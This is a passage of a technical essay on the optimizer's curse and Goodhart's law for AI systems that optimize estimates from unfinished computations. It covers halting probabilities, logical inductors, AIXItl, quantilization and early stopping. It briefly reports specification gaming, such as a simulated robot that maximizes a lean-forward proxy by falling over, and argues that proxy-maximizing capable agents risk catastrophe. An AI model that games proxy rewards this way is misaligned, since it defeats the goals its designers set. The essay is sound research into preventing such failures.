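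The gain is limited in that model because each answer's true score is an independent normal variable, so the comparisons give no information about answers that don't appear in them. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, and the largest of 2M normal variables grows only as √(log M). Real reward models do generalize from one answer to similar ones, so the good fit is somewhat surprising. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with suitably chosen comparisons, optimizing a proxy achieves a gain within a constant factor of this limit. Their theorems explain why the gain stops growing, but not why the gold score would fall.

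### Errors in approximating an ideal

When a system approximates an idealized value definition, light-tailed error is the easiest of these assumptions to satisfy. If all true values lie between 0 and 1 and the system keeps its estimates in that range, no error can exceed 1. But forcing unbounded values into a fixed range changes the definition. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading system that would stop distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones.

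However, on a bounded scale such as 0 to 1, errors can't be independent of the true value unless the estimates are perfect. An option worth 1 can't be overestimated and an option worth 0 can't be underestimated, so errors with the same distribution at every true value would have to be zero.

Stronger optimization can greatly lower the true value even when errors are bounded. Suppose that among a million options, 100 are worth 1, another 10,000 are worth 0.8, and the rest are worth 0. The system estimates these values correctly, except that it assigns a value of 1 to one in every thousand worthless options. If it accepts every option with an estimate of at least 0.8, their average true value is about 0.73. If it accepts only options with an estimate of 1, the average drops to about 0.09, because about 990 of them are worthless and only 100 are worth 1.

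Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know the tail of the error when nobody can write down the true goal, and that the strong form of Goodhart's law is therefore a plausible default for general-purpose AI. With an idealized definition, the goal has been written down, but the tail can still be unknown because measuring the errors requires true values, which the system often can't confirm. Not knowing the tail isn't enough to make the strong form a plausible default. Maier and colleagues also argue that errors can grow in the many respects that a proxy leaves unspecified, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how often they do.

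The earlier bound limits regret to twice the largest error. It doesn't require light tails or independence, but to rely on it, the system needs a guarantee that its errors are small.

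## What errors does optimization select when the estimates come from unfinished computations?

The previous two sections mostly treated errors as random, so a second study of the same option could give a different error. But if we estimate an option's value from the first 1,000 steps of an unfinished computation, anyone who repeats those steps gets the same estimate, with the same error. Repetition therefore can't average the error away, and we can call the estimate unbiased only if we mean an average over many different questions. However, we often know the direction of the error, and that direction strongly affects the result of choosing the highest estimate.

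### Rising and falling estimates

As before, v stands for true values and g for current estimates, b is the best option, and c is the option with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates only rise toward the truth, so g never exceeds v. Then v(c) ≥ g(c), and the chosen option is never worse than estimated. The system may miss a better option, but

v(b) − v(c) ≤ v(b) − g(c) ≤ v(b) − g(b).

Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the system underestimates the best option. Errors in the other estimates can't raise this limit, however large they are.

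More computing can still lead to a worse choice. Suppose option A is worth 10 and its estimate stays at 3, while option B is worth 4 and its estimate rises from 2 to 4. The system switches from A to B and loses 6. But the chosen option is always worth at least the highest current estimate, and the highest estimate never falls as the computation continues.

If the estimates only fall toward the truth, g is never below v. The highest estimate is then at least g(b), which is at least v(b), so

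v(b) − v(c) ≤ g(c) − v(c).

In this case regret is at most the disappointment. The disappointment has no upper bound, because the chosen option can be worth any amount less than its estimate. The inequality is mainly useful in hindsight. If the system picks an option with an estimate of 10 and finds that it is worth 9.5, no other option is worth more than 10, so regret is at most 0.5.

The same uncomputable quantity can give either kind of estimate, depending on whether we want more of it or less. Estimates of Kolmogorov complexity only fall as the computation continues, so when a system looks for the simplest explanation of a brain, the explanation it picks is at least as simple as estimated.

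A system that selected for high complexity would have the opposite problem. Suppose an archive can keep only its most complex text and has to choose between a million random digits and 1.1 million digits of pi. A short program prints the digits of pi, but until the search has run that program long enough, the digits of pi look more complex because there are more of them.

If a calculation starts with all of a plan's harms and finds its benefits one at a time, the estimate rises, so stopping early can only make it too low. If it starts with all the benefits and finds the harms one at a time, the estimate falls, so stopping early can only make it too high. Choosing the highest estimate then favors plans whose harms take longest to find. If the calculation finds both as it goes along, the estimate can be too high or too low.

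### A thousand options

Suppose a system has 1,000 options and knows that 990 of them are worth 1. Each of the other ten has its own program, and is worth 10 if that program never halts and 0 if it does. All ten programs halt, at steps 2¹¹, 2¹², and so on up to 2²⁰. The system runs them all in parallel and estimates each of the ten options at 10 until its program halts.

| Steps run | Options still estimated at 10 | Average error | Error of the chosen option | Regret |
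|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2¹⁵ (32,768) | 5 | 0.05 | 10 | 1 |
| 2¹⁹ (524,288) | 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| 2²⁰ (1,048,576) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, the system does more than 500 times as much computing and reduces its average error by a factor of ten. The chosen option's error stays the same because the system always switches to an option whose program hasn't halted yet. An inspector who checked 100 random options after 2¹⁹ steps would have a 90% chance of finding no error.

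This doesn't show that the system should ignore options with an estimated value of 10. If the programs of some of them never halt, a system that always takes a sure 1 gives up 9. To choose sensibly, the system needs to know roughly how often such estimates are correct.

### Convergence without a common deadline

In the example, every estimate is correct from step 2²⁰ on. Any finite set of options has such a step, even if no program can calculate it, but an infinite set may not.

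Estimates converge pointwise if, for each option and each tolerance, there is a stage after which that option's error stays within the tolerance. They converge uniformly if, for each tolerance, the same stage works for all options. Limit-computability guarantees only pointwise convergence.

Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 100 options, perhaps because the system can now consider more complicated plans. The system correctly estimates that 99 of each new hundred are worth 1. It estimates the last at 10, although it is worth 0, and corrects this when the option's program halts at the next doubling, just as the next hundred options arrive. The average error falls to 0.01 after ten doublings and 0.001 after a hundred. But exactly one option is always still overestimated, and the system always picks it, so its regret stays at 1.

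Rising estimates don't have this problem, because they never exceed the true value. Suppose there is a best option among all those that will ever arrive. Once it has arrived and its estimate is within ε of its true value, the chosen option has an estimate at least as high, and its true value is at least its estimate. Regret is then at most ε from that point on, no matter how many badly estimated options arrive later. Pointwise convergence is therefore enough for regret to vanish, even though the largest error may never shrink.

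A system with falling estimates can't always remove its largest errors by considering new options more slowly, even though this gives the old estimates more time to settle. Suppose every program defines an option worth 10 if the program never halts and 0 if it does, and the system estimates 10 until it sees the program halt. To be sure of its estimates for all programs of up to n bits, the system would have to wait BB(n) steps, and the busy beaver function BB eventually outgrows every computable schedule. So for every large enough n, at least one option is still overestimated by 10 at the scheduled time. Whether the system picks such an option depends on how it chooses among the options estimated at 10, many of which really are worth 10.

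### What a long run says about halting

Shrinkage corrects for overestimation when the prior is right, so a similar correction is worth trying here. If an option's estimate is still 10, its corrected estimate is 10 times the probability that its program never halts. The system should therefore prefer that option to a sure 1 only if this probability is above 10%.

Suppose we add to the thousand options one whose program never halts, and tell the system that this is true of exactly one of the eleven programs still running after 1,000 steps. At that point, an option picked at random from the eleven has an expected value of 10/11, or about 0.91, so the system takes a sure 1 instead. After 2¹² steps, nine programs are still running, the expected value is 10/9, and the gamble is worthwhile. This is the best the system can do on average, but it depends on knowing that exactly one of the eleven programs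 never halts.

D'Abramo argues in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, using Bayes' rule, that under some general conditions the probability that a program will halt later becomes as small as we like once it has run for long enough. Suppose half the programs from some source never halt, and 99% of the others halt within T steps. A program still running at step T then has a probability of 0.005/0.505, or about 1%, of halting later. A suitable T exists for any fixed source because every program that halts does so at a finite time.

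Calculating T is the harder problem. Suppose we choose a program by tossing coins, as in the definition of Omega. If we could calculate, for every k, a time after which the probability of a later halt is below 2⁻ᵏ, we could compute Omega, which no program can do. Among programs of at most k bits, the one that halts last runs for BB(k) steps, and the coin tosses produce it with a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. To bring the probability of a later halt below about one in a million, we therefore have to wait at least BB(20) steps.

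In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) use the busy beaver function to describe what fraction of halting programs take a long time to halt. They work with optimal machines, which are programming languages in which programs are as short as possible up to a fixed number of bits. They also show that the fraction of programs that halt on such machines does not converge, so there is no single base rate to start from.

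### A computable waiting time

Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, give a computable waiting time. For every k, they find a T such that an N-bit program still running at time T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. This doesn't contradict the argument about Omega, because their probability means something different.

One approach chooses both a program and a running time at random, drawing the time from a postulated computable distribution. Under any such distribution, very long times are rare. The probability that the chosen time is after T and is also the program's halting time is at most the probability that it is after T, which we can calculate. With one constructed distribution, a T slightly larger than k is enough, up to a constant that depends on the machine, regardless of the program's length.

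This result mostly reflects how rarely the assumed distribution produces a late time, not the fraction of programs that halt late. Calude and Stay call the assumption crucial and the choice of distribution "paramount". A system that treated the result as a frequency would stop waiting far too soon.

They support the assumption with an argument about which halting times are possible. If an N-bit program halts, a slightly longer program can run it, count its steps and print the result, so the halting time has a description of about N bits. But a number larger than about 2²ᴺ has at least 2N binary digits, and very few numbers of that size have such a short description. An N-bit program still running after about 2²ᴺ steps can therefore halt only at one of those few times.

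This is correct, but it counts halting times rather than programs. A million programs that all halt at the same step add only one halting time to the count. There are only 2ᴺ programs of N bits and each halts at most once, so their halting times would be rare among all numbers even if every program halted late.

The threshold is also impractical, as Calude and Stay point out. They cite a 3,484-bit program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. We would have to run it for about 10²¹⁰⁰ steps to pass the threshold. We could make the threshold tiny by designing a universal machine on which the same search is a one-bit program, but we would learn nothing new about Goldbach's conjecture by doing so.

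Experiments give some support to the idea that programs usually halt early or never. Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002), in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, ran every program of up to 84 bits on a particular register machine for up to 100 instructions, and proved that those still running would never halt. But each symbol takes seven bits on that machine, so these programs have at most twelve symbols, and the researchers still needed a proof to show that the rest would run forever.

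*Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021) cites two algorithms for the halting problem by Calude and Dumitrescu, a probabilistic one from 2018 and a statistical one from 2020. Both are anytime algorithms, which can run a program up to a cutoff and then answer that it never halts, with some bound on the probability of error.

Statistics might supply the cutoff without an assumed distribution. Suppose we collect 999 halting programs from some source and set the cutoff at their longest running time. Another halting program from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the thousand, so it has at most a 1/1,000 chance of running past the cutoff. But the sample is hard to collect. We recognize a halting program by waiting until it halts, so the slowest ones are the most likely to be missing.

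### The chosen program is not a typical one

Even perfect statistics about random programs may be a poor guide to the program behind a chosen option. Suppose there are a million options, each with a program that is still running, and an option's estimated value is wrong if its program ever halts. If only 100 of the programs will halt, a random program has a 0.01% chance of halting. But suppose only 200 options have the highest estimate, 10, and these include all 100 whose programs will halt. A system that chooses an option with the highest estimate will then be wrong about its value half the time.

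There are two reasons to expect something like this. First, very valuable options are probably rare, so even a few overestimated options can make up a large share of those that seem very valuable. Second, a system that searches many plans for a high estimate may find plans whose estimates are high only because their flaws take very long to appear, even if nobody designed those plans to deceive it.

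A Bayesian would correctly reply that the system should use statistics for options with a promised value of 10, which would give the right figure of 50% in the example. But to compute these statistics, the system needs many earlier options with that promised value whose true values it has since learned. If it searches harder and starts to find options with a promised value of 20, it needs new statistics. A general method would have to learn from its own past choices, whatever rule it used to make them.

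### Forecasts that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) shows that logical inductors come fairly close to this. A logical inductor revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences every day, while a separate, slower process produces proofs. We can think of each probability as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof appeared, make 50 cents on each.

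A trader exploits a market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit if the trader must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor and prove that its probability for each sentence converges.

Logical inductors are good at predicting whether some programs halt. If an efficient method generates an endless list of programs that all halt, the probability that an inductor assigns on day n to the n-th program halting approaches 1 as n grows, even if the programs run for far longer than n days. In the example where each doubling brings a new false promise, an inductor that makes one forecast per doubling would learn to expect each new promise to be false, even before its program halts. The system would then give the promised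 10 almost no weight and take a sure 1.

This works because the false promises follow a pattern that an efficient program can generate. If the inductor's theory can prove that each program on an efficiently generated list runs forever, the probability of halting approaches 0 along the list. If a program never halts but the theory cannot prove it, the program's probability of halting stays above 0 even in the limit. The inductor still learns to assign a low probability to a halt within any computable number of steps.

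### Unbiased even after selection

The result most relevant to the optimizer's curse is a theorem called "unbiasedness from feedback". Let Pᵢ be the probability that the inductor gives to the i-th question on day i, and let Tᵢ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Under certain conditions,

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ → 0,

where both sums run over the questions up to day n, and n goes to infinity. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and pick out the questions we care about. The conditions are:

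- An efficient program writes down the questions, and each has a proof or a disproof.
- The weights add up to infinity.
- The weights can depend on the inductor's probabilities up to that day, but only continuously and through an efficiently computable formula.
- The questions with positive weight are far enough apart that a program can compute the answer to each before the inductor has to forecast the next.

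The third condition lets the weights represent a selection rule. For example, we can give full weight to questions with a probability above 0.9, none to those below 0.89, and let the weight rise steadily in between. The theorem then implies that, on average in the long run, the inductor doesn't overestimate the questions it is confident about. If it did, a trader could profit by selling shares in those questions.

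The fourth condition keeps the trader's risk bounded. If each answer arrives before the next forecast, the trader can settle one bet before making another. Otherwise its open bets may pile up and expose it to unlimited losses, in which case it doesn't count as exploiting the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version for expected values between 0 and 1, which covers choices between several options. Suppose a system has ten options each day it chooses, and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend continuously on the estimates and strongly favor the highest. If the days are far enough apart, its average disappointment goes to zero. Unlike shrinkage, this doesn't require anyone to supply the right prior or the size of the errors.

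Always taking the highest estimate isn't continuous, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch the choice. Suppose an option is worth 1 if the inductor's probability that it is worth 1 is below 0.5 on the day of choice, and 0 otherwise. When a new such option comes up each day, the inductor's probabilities approach 0.5. Suppose also that a system chooses each day between the new option and a sure 0.5, and takes the option whenever the inductor's probability is at least 0.5. The option is worth 0 whenever the system takes it and 1 whenever it doesn't, so the regret is 0.5 every time.

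If the system instead tosses a fair coin when the estimates are equal, and changes its probabilities gradually around that point, the theorem applies and the disappointment averages out to zero. The average regret is still about 0.25, because the system can't predict on which days the option is worth 1. Calibration removes overestimates that an efficient trader could predict, but it doesn't make every estimate accurate.

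### Feedback that comes late or never

If the answers come too late, a weaker theorem still applies to questions that have a proof or disproof. The average bias keeps returning close to zero, but it may not stay there. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with questions in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the questions in a group have the same answer, which depends on whether a certain digit of pi is even, and that digit is much too far out to calculate in time.

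A probability of 50% is reasonable for each question. But if the answer for the group of 1,000 is yes, then at least 90% of the first 1,111 answers are yes. If the answer for the next group, of 10,000, is no, then at least 90% of the first 11,111 answers are no. A system that relied on its average record would look far too pessimistic after the group of 1,000 and far too optimistic after the group of 10,000.

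Other questions are never answered. Suppose a system has chosen 1,000 options like option B from the first section, each worth 1 if a particular program never halts and 0 if it does. If 50 of the programs have halted so far and the system has no proofs about the others, the share of bad choices could be anything from 5% to 100%. The theorem doesn't cover questions that have neither a proof nor a disproof.

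Feedback can also depend on what the system does. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent may wrongly judge an action to be bad, not take it, and so never receive the evidence that would correct the mistake. If a system learns only the values of the options it chooses, its estimates for those can become unbiased while it keeps underestimating a much better option. Its average disappointment would then be zero, but its regret could be large. This problem doesn't arise if the system can finish computing an option's value without choosing it.

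### One final choice

A single irreversible choice fails the second condition, because one choice has a weight of at most 1 and the weights have to add up to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its probabilities in any way on finitely many days. For instance, we could set every probability to 0 on day 23. If the system makes its final choice that day, none of the theorems about long-run behavior guarantees anything about that choice.

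We might hope to calculate a day after which the probabilities are safe to use. For a logical inductor over ordinary arithmetic, that is impossible even for the sentences that have proofs. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any whole number k, a day after which the sentence's probability would stay above 1 − 1/k if it had a proof. We could then find out whether any sentence has a proof by running two searches side by side:

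- One search looks for a proof of the sentence.
- The other looks for some k and some day after the calculated one on which the probability is 1 − 1/k or lower.

If the sentence has a proof, the first search finds it and the second finds nothing. If it has no proof, its probability converges to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds for a large enough k. One of the searches would therefore always stop, giving us a general method for deciding which sentences are provable in arithmetic. No such method exists, because it would solve the halting problem.

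## Which rules of choice carry a guarantee without a known convergence rate?

Without a known convergence rate, a system can't calculate when its estimates are good enough to act on. A rule of choice can still carry a guarantee if it relies on something else, such as a proof about the chosen option, the safety of ordinary behavior, a bound on how badly the estimates can mislead, or the ability to undo a choice.

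### Choosing the highest proven value

Marcus Hutter designed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that acts only on bounds it has proved. The letters t and l stand for limits on computing time and program length. Leike describes the procedure:

1. Go through all proofs up to some length n in a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.
2. Look for proofs about programs of up to l bits that output an action and a number at every step. Keep a program if a proof shows that its number never exceeds the true expected reward of following that program from then on.
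3. Before each action, run every program on the list for at most t steps, and take the action of the one with the highest number.

The rule assumes that the formal system proves only true statements. Proven values therefore never exceed true values, so the guarantee for estimates that only rise also applies here. The chosen option is worth at least its proven value, and regret is at most the gap between the best option's true and proven values. This holds even for a single irreversible choice.

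When AIXItl makes many choices in a row, it can get less reward than the bound it relied on. Each number is a lower bound on the reward from following one program from then on, but AIXItl picks a program afresh at every step. Suppose a program correctly outputs 0.5 today and, too cautiously, 0 tomorrow. AIXItl may then switch to a program that outputs 0.1 and get less than the 0.5 that sticking with the first program would have guaranteed.

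In the previous section's example, 990 of the thousand options are worth 1, and each of the other ten looks worth 10 until its program halts, which reveals that it is worth 0. After 1,000 steps the system can prove that the 990 options are worth 1, but only that the ten traps are worth at least 0, so it correctly chooses an option worth 1. If we add an option that really is worth 10 because its program never halts, the system chooses it as soon as it finds a proof that the program never halts. If the formal system contains no such proof, the system keeps choosing an option worth 1 forever, and its regret stays at 9.

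Whether the proven values approach the true ones therefore depends on which statements have proofs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that a lower semicomputable value function can be used to show that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of the proof system. Lower semicomputability helps because the estimates only rise, so each one is a provable lower bound on the true value. If the estimate of an option's value reaches 0.7 at stage one million, a record of the calculation proves that the option is worth at least 0.7. Every number below the true value can eventually be proved to be a lower bound in this way. Falling estimates don't prove lower bounds, and for options like B some true lower bounds have no proof at all, since otherwise a search for proofs would solve the halting problem.

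A record of one calculation isn't quite enough for AIXItl, which needs a proof that a program's numbers are valid after every possible history. Leike shows how this can fail. Let q be a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, but Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove this. Leike builds a universal machine that, at step k, first runs q for k steps. If q has halted, the machine outputs 2, which is too high because no policy is worth more than 1. Otherwise it runs the given program as usual.

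Since q never halts, this machine behaves like an ordinary one. But a proof that some program's numbers are always valid on it would also prove that q never halts, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. Peano arithmetic therefore can't verify any program, and AIXItl's list stays empty however large t, l and n are. Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom solves the problem for this machine, but not for a similar one built from the stronger system. No sensible designer would choose such a machine, so the example mainly shows that the formal system is another possible source of failure.

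Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" because an anytime algorithm can approximate AIXI without proofs and converges to it. He is right if convergence is the aim. But unlike a proven value, the anytime algorithm gives no bound on its error at the moment of choice. When the value is lower semicomputable, its estimates only rise, so a system can have both convergence and a bound by choosing the option with the highest current estimate. Proof search is most useful when estimates can also fall.

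### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that needs no proofs about individual options. A system that follows it, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the options that score well among those that a trusted source, such as a person, might have chosen, rather than taking the option with the highest estimate. She motivates the rule with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash. The example is in the abstract quoted in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

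Let D(a) be the probability of option a under a base distribution D. The system ranks the options by their estimates and keeps the top-ranked options whose total probability under D is q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D. At q = 1 it samples from D itself, and as q goes to 0 it approaches picking the option with the highest estimate among those D might produce.

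The guarantee follows from one observation. Inside the top fraction, each option's probability grows from D(a) to D(a)/q, and outside it drops to 0. An option on the boundary gets something in between. So no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost C(a) that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) C(a) = (expected cost of the base distribution)/q.

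It is enough for somebody to know that the average cost under the base distribution is low; the system doesn't need to know which options are costly.

In the example with a thousand options, if the base distribution is uniform and each trap has a cost of 1, the base cost is 0.01. After 1,000 steps, all ten traps are at the top of the ranking.

| Rule | Expected true value | Expected cost | Bound on the cost |
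|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw (q = 1) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Top 1% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest estimate | 0 | 1 | none |

The bound is tight in the first three rows. But the only options with unusually high estimates here are traps, so a uniform draw (q = 1) does better than quantilizing with any smaller q.

It does help in the earlier example with a million options, where 100 are worth 1, another 10,000 are worth 0.8, and the rest are worth 0, but the system wrongly assigns a value of 1 to about 990 of the worthless ones. Drawing uniformly from all the options yields 0.008 on average, and choosing the highest estimate yields about 0.09. Drawing from the top 1% by estimate yields about 0.72, because most of those options are worth 0.8.

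A system that knew only the average overestimation under the base distribution, k, could have predicted this. If g stands for estimates,

expected true value ≥ (average of g over the top fraction) − k/q.

Here k is 0.00099. The average estimate in the top 1% is about 0.82, and k/q is about 0.10, so the guaranteed value is about 0.72. The system can calculate this guarantee for different values of q and use the q that gives the highest guarantee.

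Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers the case where we know only the average net error, in which underestimates can cancel overestimates. If no option is underestimated, the guarantee is the same, and quantilizing has the best guarantee of all rules that draw on the base distribution. But if options can be underestimated by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 0.99 when c and q are both 0.01. This happens because small underestimates on ordinary options can cancel large overestimates on a few others, and the quantilizer may select those few.

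Carey also proves that if overestimation has a known limit but underestimation doesn't, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating. If neither has a known limit, only imitation has any guarantee. So quantilizing is best suited to estimates that only fall toward the truth, since these are never too low. If estimates only rise toward the truth, the system can choose the option with the highest estimate.

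Carey's small experiments in three simulated tasks gave mixed results. In one task, the proxy reward measured how far a robot leaned forward, while the true reward was for moving forward and staying up. A maximizer learned to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers got more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the robot task, clearly did better than imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task of the three where the theory provides a guarantee.

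The guarantee weakens when a system quantilizes many decisions separately, because the factors of 1/q multiply. With q = 1/8, the system can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as the base distribution would. The bound on each decision is still enough if each action does its harm separately. But some harms come only from a combination of actions, such as selling a stock at exactly the moments that set off a panic. After twenty decisions with q = 0.1, a harmful combination could be up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the factor at 1/q, though it requires a base distribution over plans.

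Drawing n options from the base distribution and taking the one with the highest estimate has a similar guarantee. An option a can win only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most n·D(a), so the expected cost is at most n times the expected cost under the base distribution. This method has a practical advantage when there are too many options to rank, because it compares only the n drawn. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum GreaterWrong, presents quantilizers more as a theoretical tool than as a design anyone could build.

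### Stopping before the proxy misleads

If the true value first rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger, a system could stop near the turning point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to stop before the fall, given a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

The analysis covers environments with finitely many states and actions. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Its expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies, and a policy gets more reward by moving in that direction. If the proxy's direction differs from the true one by a small angle, both rewards rise together at first. But the frequencies have limits. For example, none can be negative.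 When optimization reaches such a limit, it has to change direction to stay within it. The proxy may keep rising in the new direction while the true reward falls.

Suppose we know that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, where θ is less than 90°. If the path currently makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true one. As long as φ + θ is at most 90°, the true reward can't fall. This condition is equivalent to

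cos φ ≥ sin θ.

The system can check the condition because cos φ is how fast the proxy rises per unit of movement, divided by the fastest possible rate. With θ = 30°, the system stops once the proxy rises at less than half the fastest possible rate. Under steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the rate never increases along the path, so once the condition fails, it doesn't hold again.

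Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Given the correct angle, early stopping prevented all of these falls. But it often stopped too early, because it has to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle. On average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

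The guarantee fails if the bound on the angle is wrong. Suppose a system starts with a uniform draw from our thousand options and adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected estimate. The estimate rises fastest when the system shifts probability equally from all ordinary options to all ten traps. The true value falls all along this path, because the proxy and the true values point in exactly opposite directions, at an angle of 180°. But a system that used any bound below 90° would continue, because the proxy would be rising at the fastest possible rate. It would stop only when all the probability was on the traps and its expected true value had dropped from 0.99 to 0.

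For unfinished calculations, a bound on the angle isn't much easier to get than a convergence rate. If a program could calculate valid bounds at every stage and these bounds shrank to zero, we could compute the direction of the true reward to any precision. The bounds would then give a convergence rate for everything about the reward that affects the choice of policy. A fixed bound such as 30° requires less, but we would still have to know at what stage it starts to hold.

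In later work, Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the turning point where optimization should stop, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. This conclusion is reasonable, but if we can't locate the turning point, we also can't tell whether a given limit comes before it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical argument for such a limit. They compare a very capable agent that maximizes a proxy with a policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable agent produces catastrophic results unless its proxy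 contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and even produces valuable results, but someone has to know what that amount is.

Marklund and colleagues show that if the agent learns about the true reward only through the designer's message, that message must contain at least as many bits as the proxy carries about the true reward. An idealized value definition might meet this requirement with a shorter message, such as "whatever this process converges to", which can specify a whole utility function because the agent works out the rest for itself. This helps only once the agent has worked out enough of the function, because until then it is still optimizing a proxy.

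### Waiting, and choices that can be undone

A system that waits until stage T avoids every mistake that its calculation corrects by then. No program can compute in general how large T must be to correct every mistake, so waiting alone gives no guarantee about the mistakes that remain. The system can also end up waiting forever, as in the earlier example where it is always better to act one step later.

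Delay is more useful if the system can act in the meantime and change its choice later. Suppose that every day it can take either a sure 1/2 or an option that is worth 1 if program p never halts and 0 if it does. It takes the uncertain option until p halts, and the sure 1/2 from then on. If p halts on day N, the system has lost 1/2 on each of N days and loses nothing afterward. Its average loss per day therefore goes to zero, although no general method can calculate how long this will take.

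The guarantee is weaker if later days count for less. If each day counts 1% less than the one before and p halts on day 1,000, less than 0.01% of the total weight remains when the system corrects its mistake, so it has lost nearly as much as a system that never corrects it.

Leike proves a related result for an agent that is uncertain about its environment and uses Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Its average regret is guaranteed to go to zero if the environment has no traps, meaning that the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

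A reversible choice can cost more than a permanent one. Suppose a town's calculation will recommend crossing a river every day until p halts, and the town wants to follow it. A ferry costs 1 a day, and a bridge costs 100. The town can use the ferry for 100 days and then build the bridge. If p halts on day 100 or earlier, the town has spent the minimum. If p halts later or never, the town spends 200, while a town that knew this in advance would have spent 100. So whatever p does, the town spends at most twice the minimum. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after the choice between renting and buying skis without knowing how often one will ski.

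This works because an unneeded bridge wastes only its price. But suppose building it destroys a valley and, under the definition, this is a loss of 10,000 if p ever halts. However long the town waits, p might halt the day after construction begins. In the worst case the town loses as much as if it had built at once, plus the cost of the ferry. Waiting makes this less likely, but as we saw for programs chosen by coin tosses, no program can calculate how long to wait to bring the probability of a later halt below any chosen level. The town could instead keep using the ferry until somebody proves that p never halts. It would then never destroy the valley by mistake, but it might pay for the ferry forever.

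### Which assumptions could hold for an idealized definition?

| Rule | What takes the place of a rate | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proven value | A formal system that proves only truths | The chosen option is worth at least its proven value | Misses good options that have no proof |
| Quantilizing | A base distribution with low average overestimation k | Average overestimation is at most k/q | Rarely takes the best option |
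| Early stopping | A correct bound on the angle between proxy and true reward | True reward doesn't fall during optimization | Often stops too early |
| Acting and revising | Converging guesses and mistakes that can be undone | Average loss goes to zero | Mistakes can last a very long time |

The assumption behind proven values is the easiest to accept, because hardly anyone doubts that ordinary arithmetic proves only truths. Finding a definition that allows useful proofs is harder. The worst-case (Choquet) value allows them if the utility function meets the conditions given earlier, because its estimates only rise. It is hard to imagine a proof about what the emulated people in Skalse and Shovelain's process will conclude after many years of debate.

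June Ku's definition is in between. The best explanation of a brain is provably at least as simple as the simplest one found so far, but this doesn't bound how well an action serves the person. In the earlier example, a slightly shorter program reverses the verdict on whether Ann wants company. A cautious system could look for actions that are good under every explanation that might still turn out to be the simplest, such as offering Ann an invitation she can easily decline.

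For quantilizing, the obvious base distribution is what people ordinarily do, since we have long experience with ordinary actions and most don't lead to disaster. But the guarantee depends on how much the system overestimates these actions, on average, relative to the idealized definition. It could overestimate them a lot if ideal reflection would condemn a common practice, such as factory farming, and the current estimates leave out animals. The same could happen if ordinary actions have big unforeseen effects, both good and bad. These may cancel out on average when people act, but a quantilizer might select the actions with bad effects and leave out those with good ones.

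Random behavior might be a safer base because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, causing great harm usually takes competence. But doing anything useful usually takes competence too. If only one random policy in 10³⁰ accomplishes the task, the system needs a q of about 10⁻³⁰ to find it, and the bound on the expected cost is then about 10³⁰ times the base cost. Human behavior allows a much larger q, but we can be less sure that its base cost is low.

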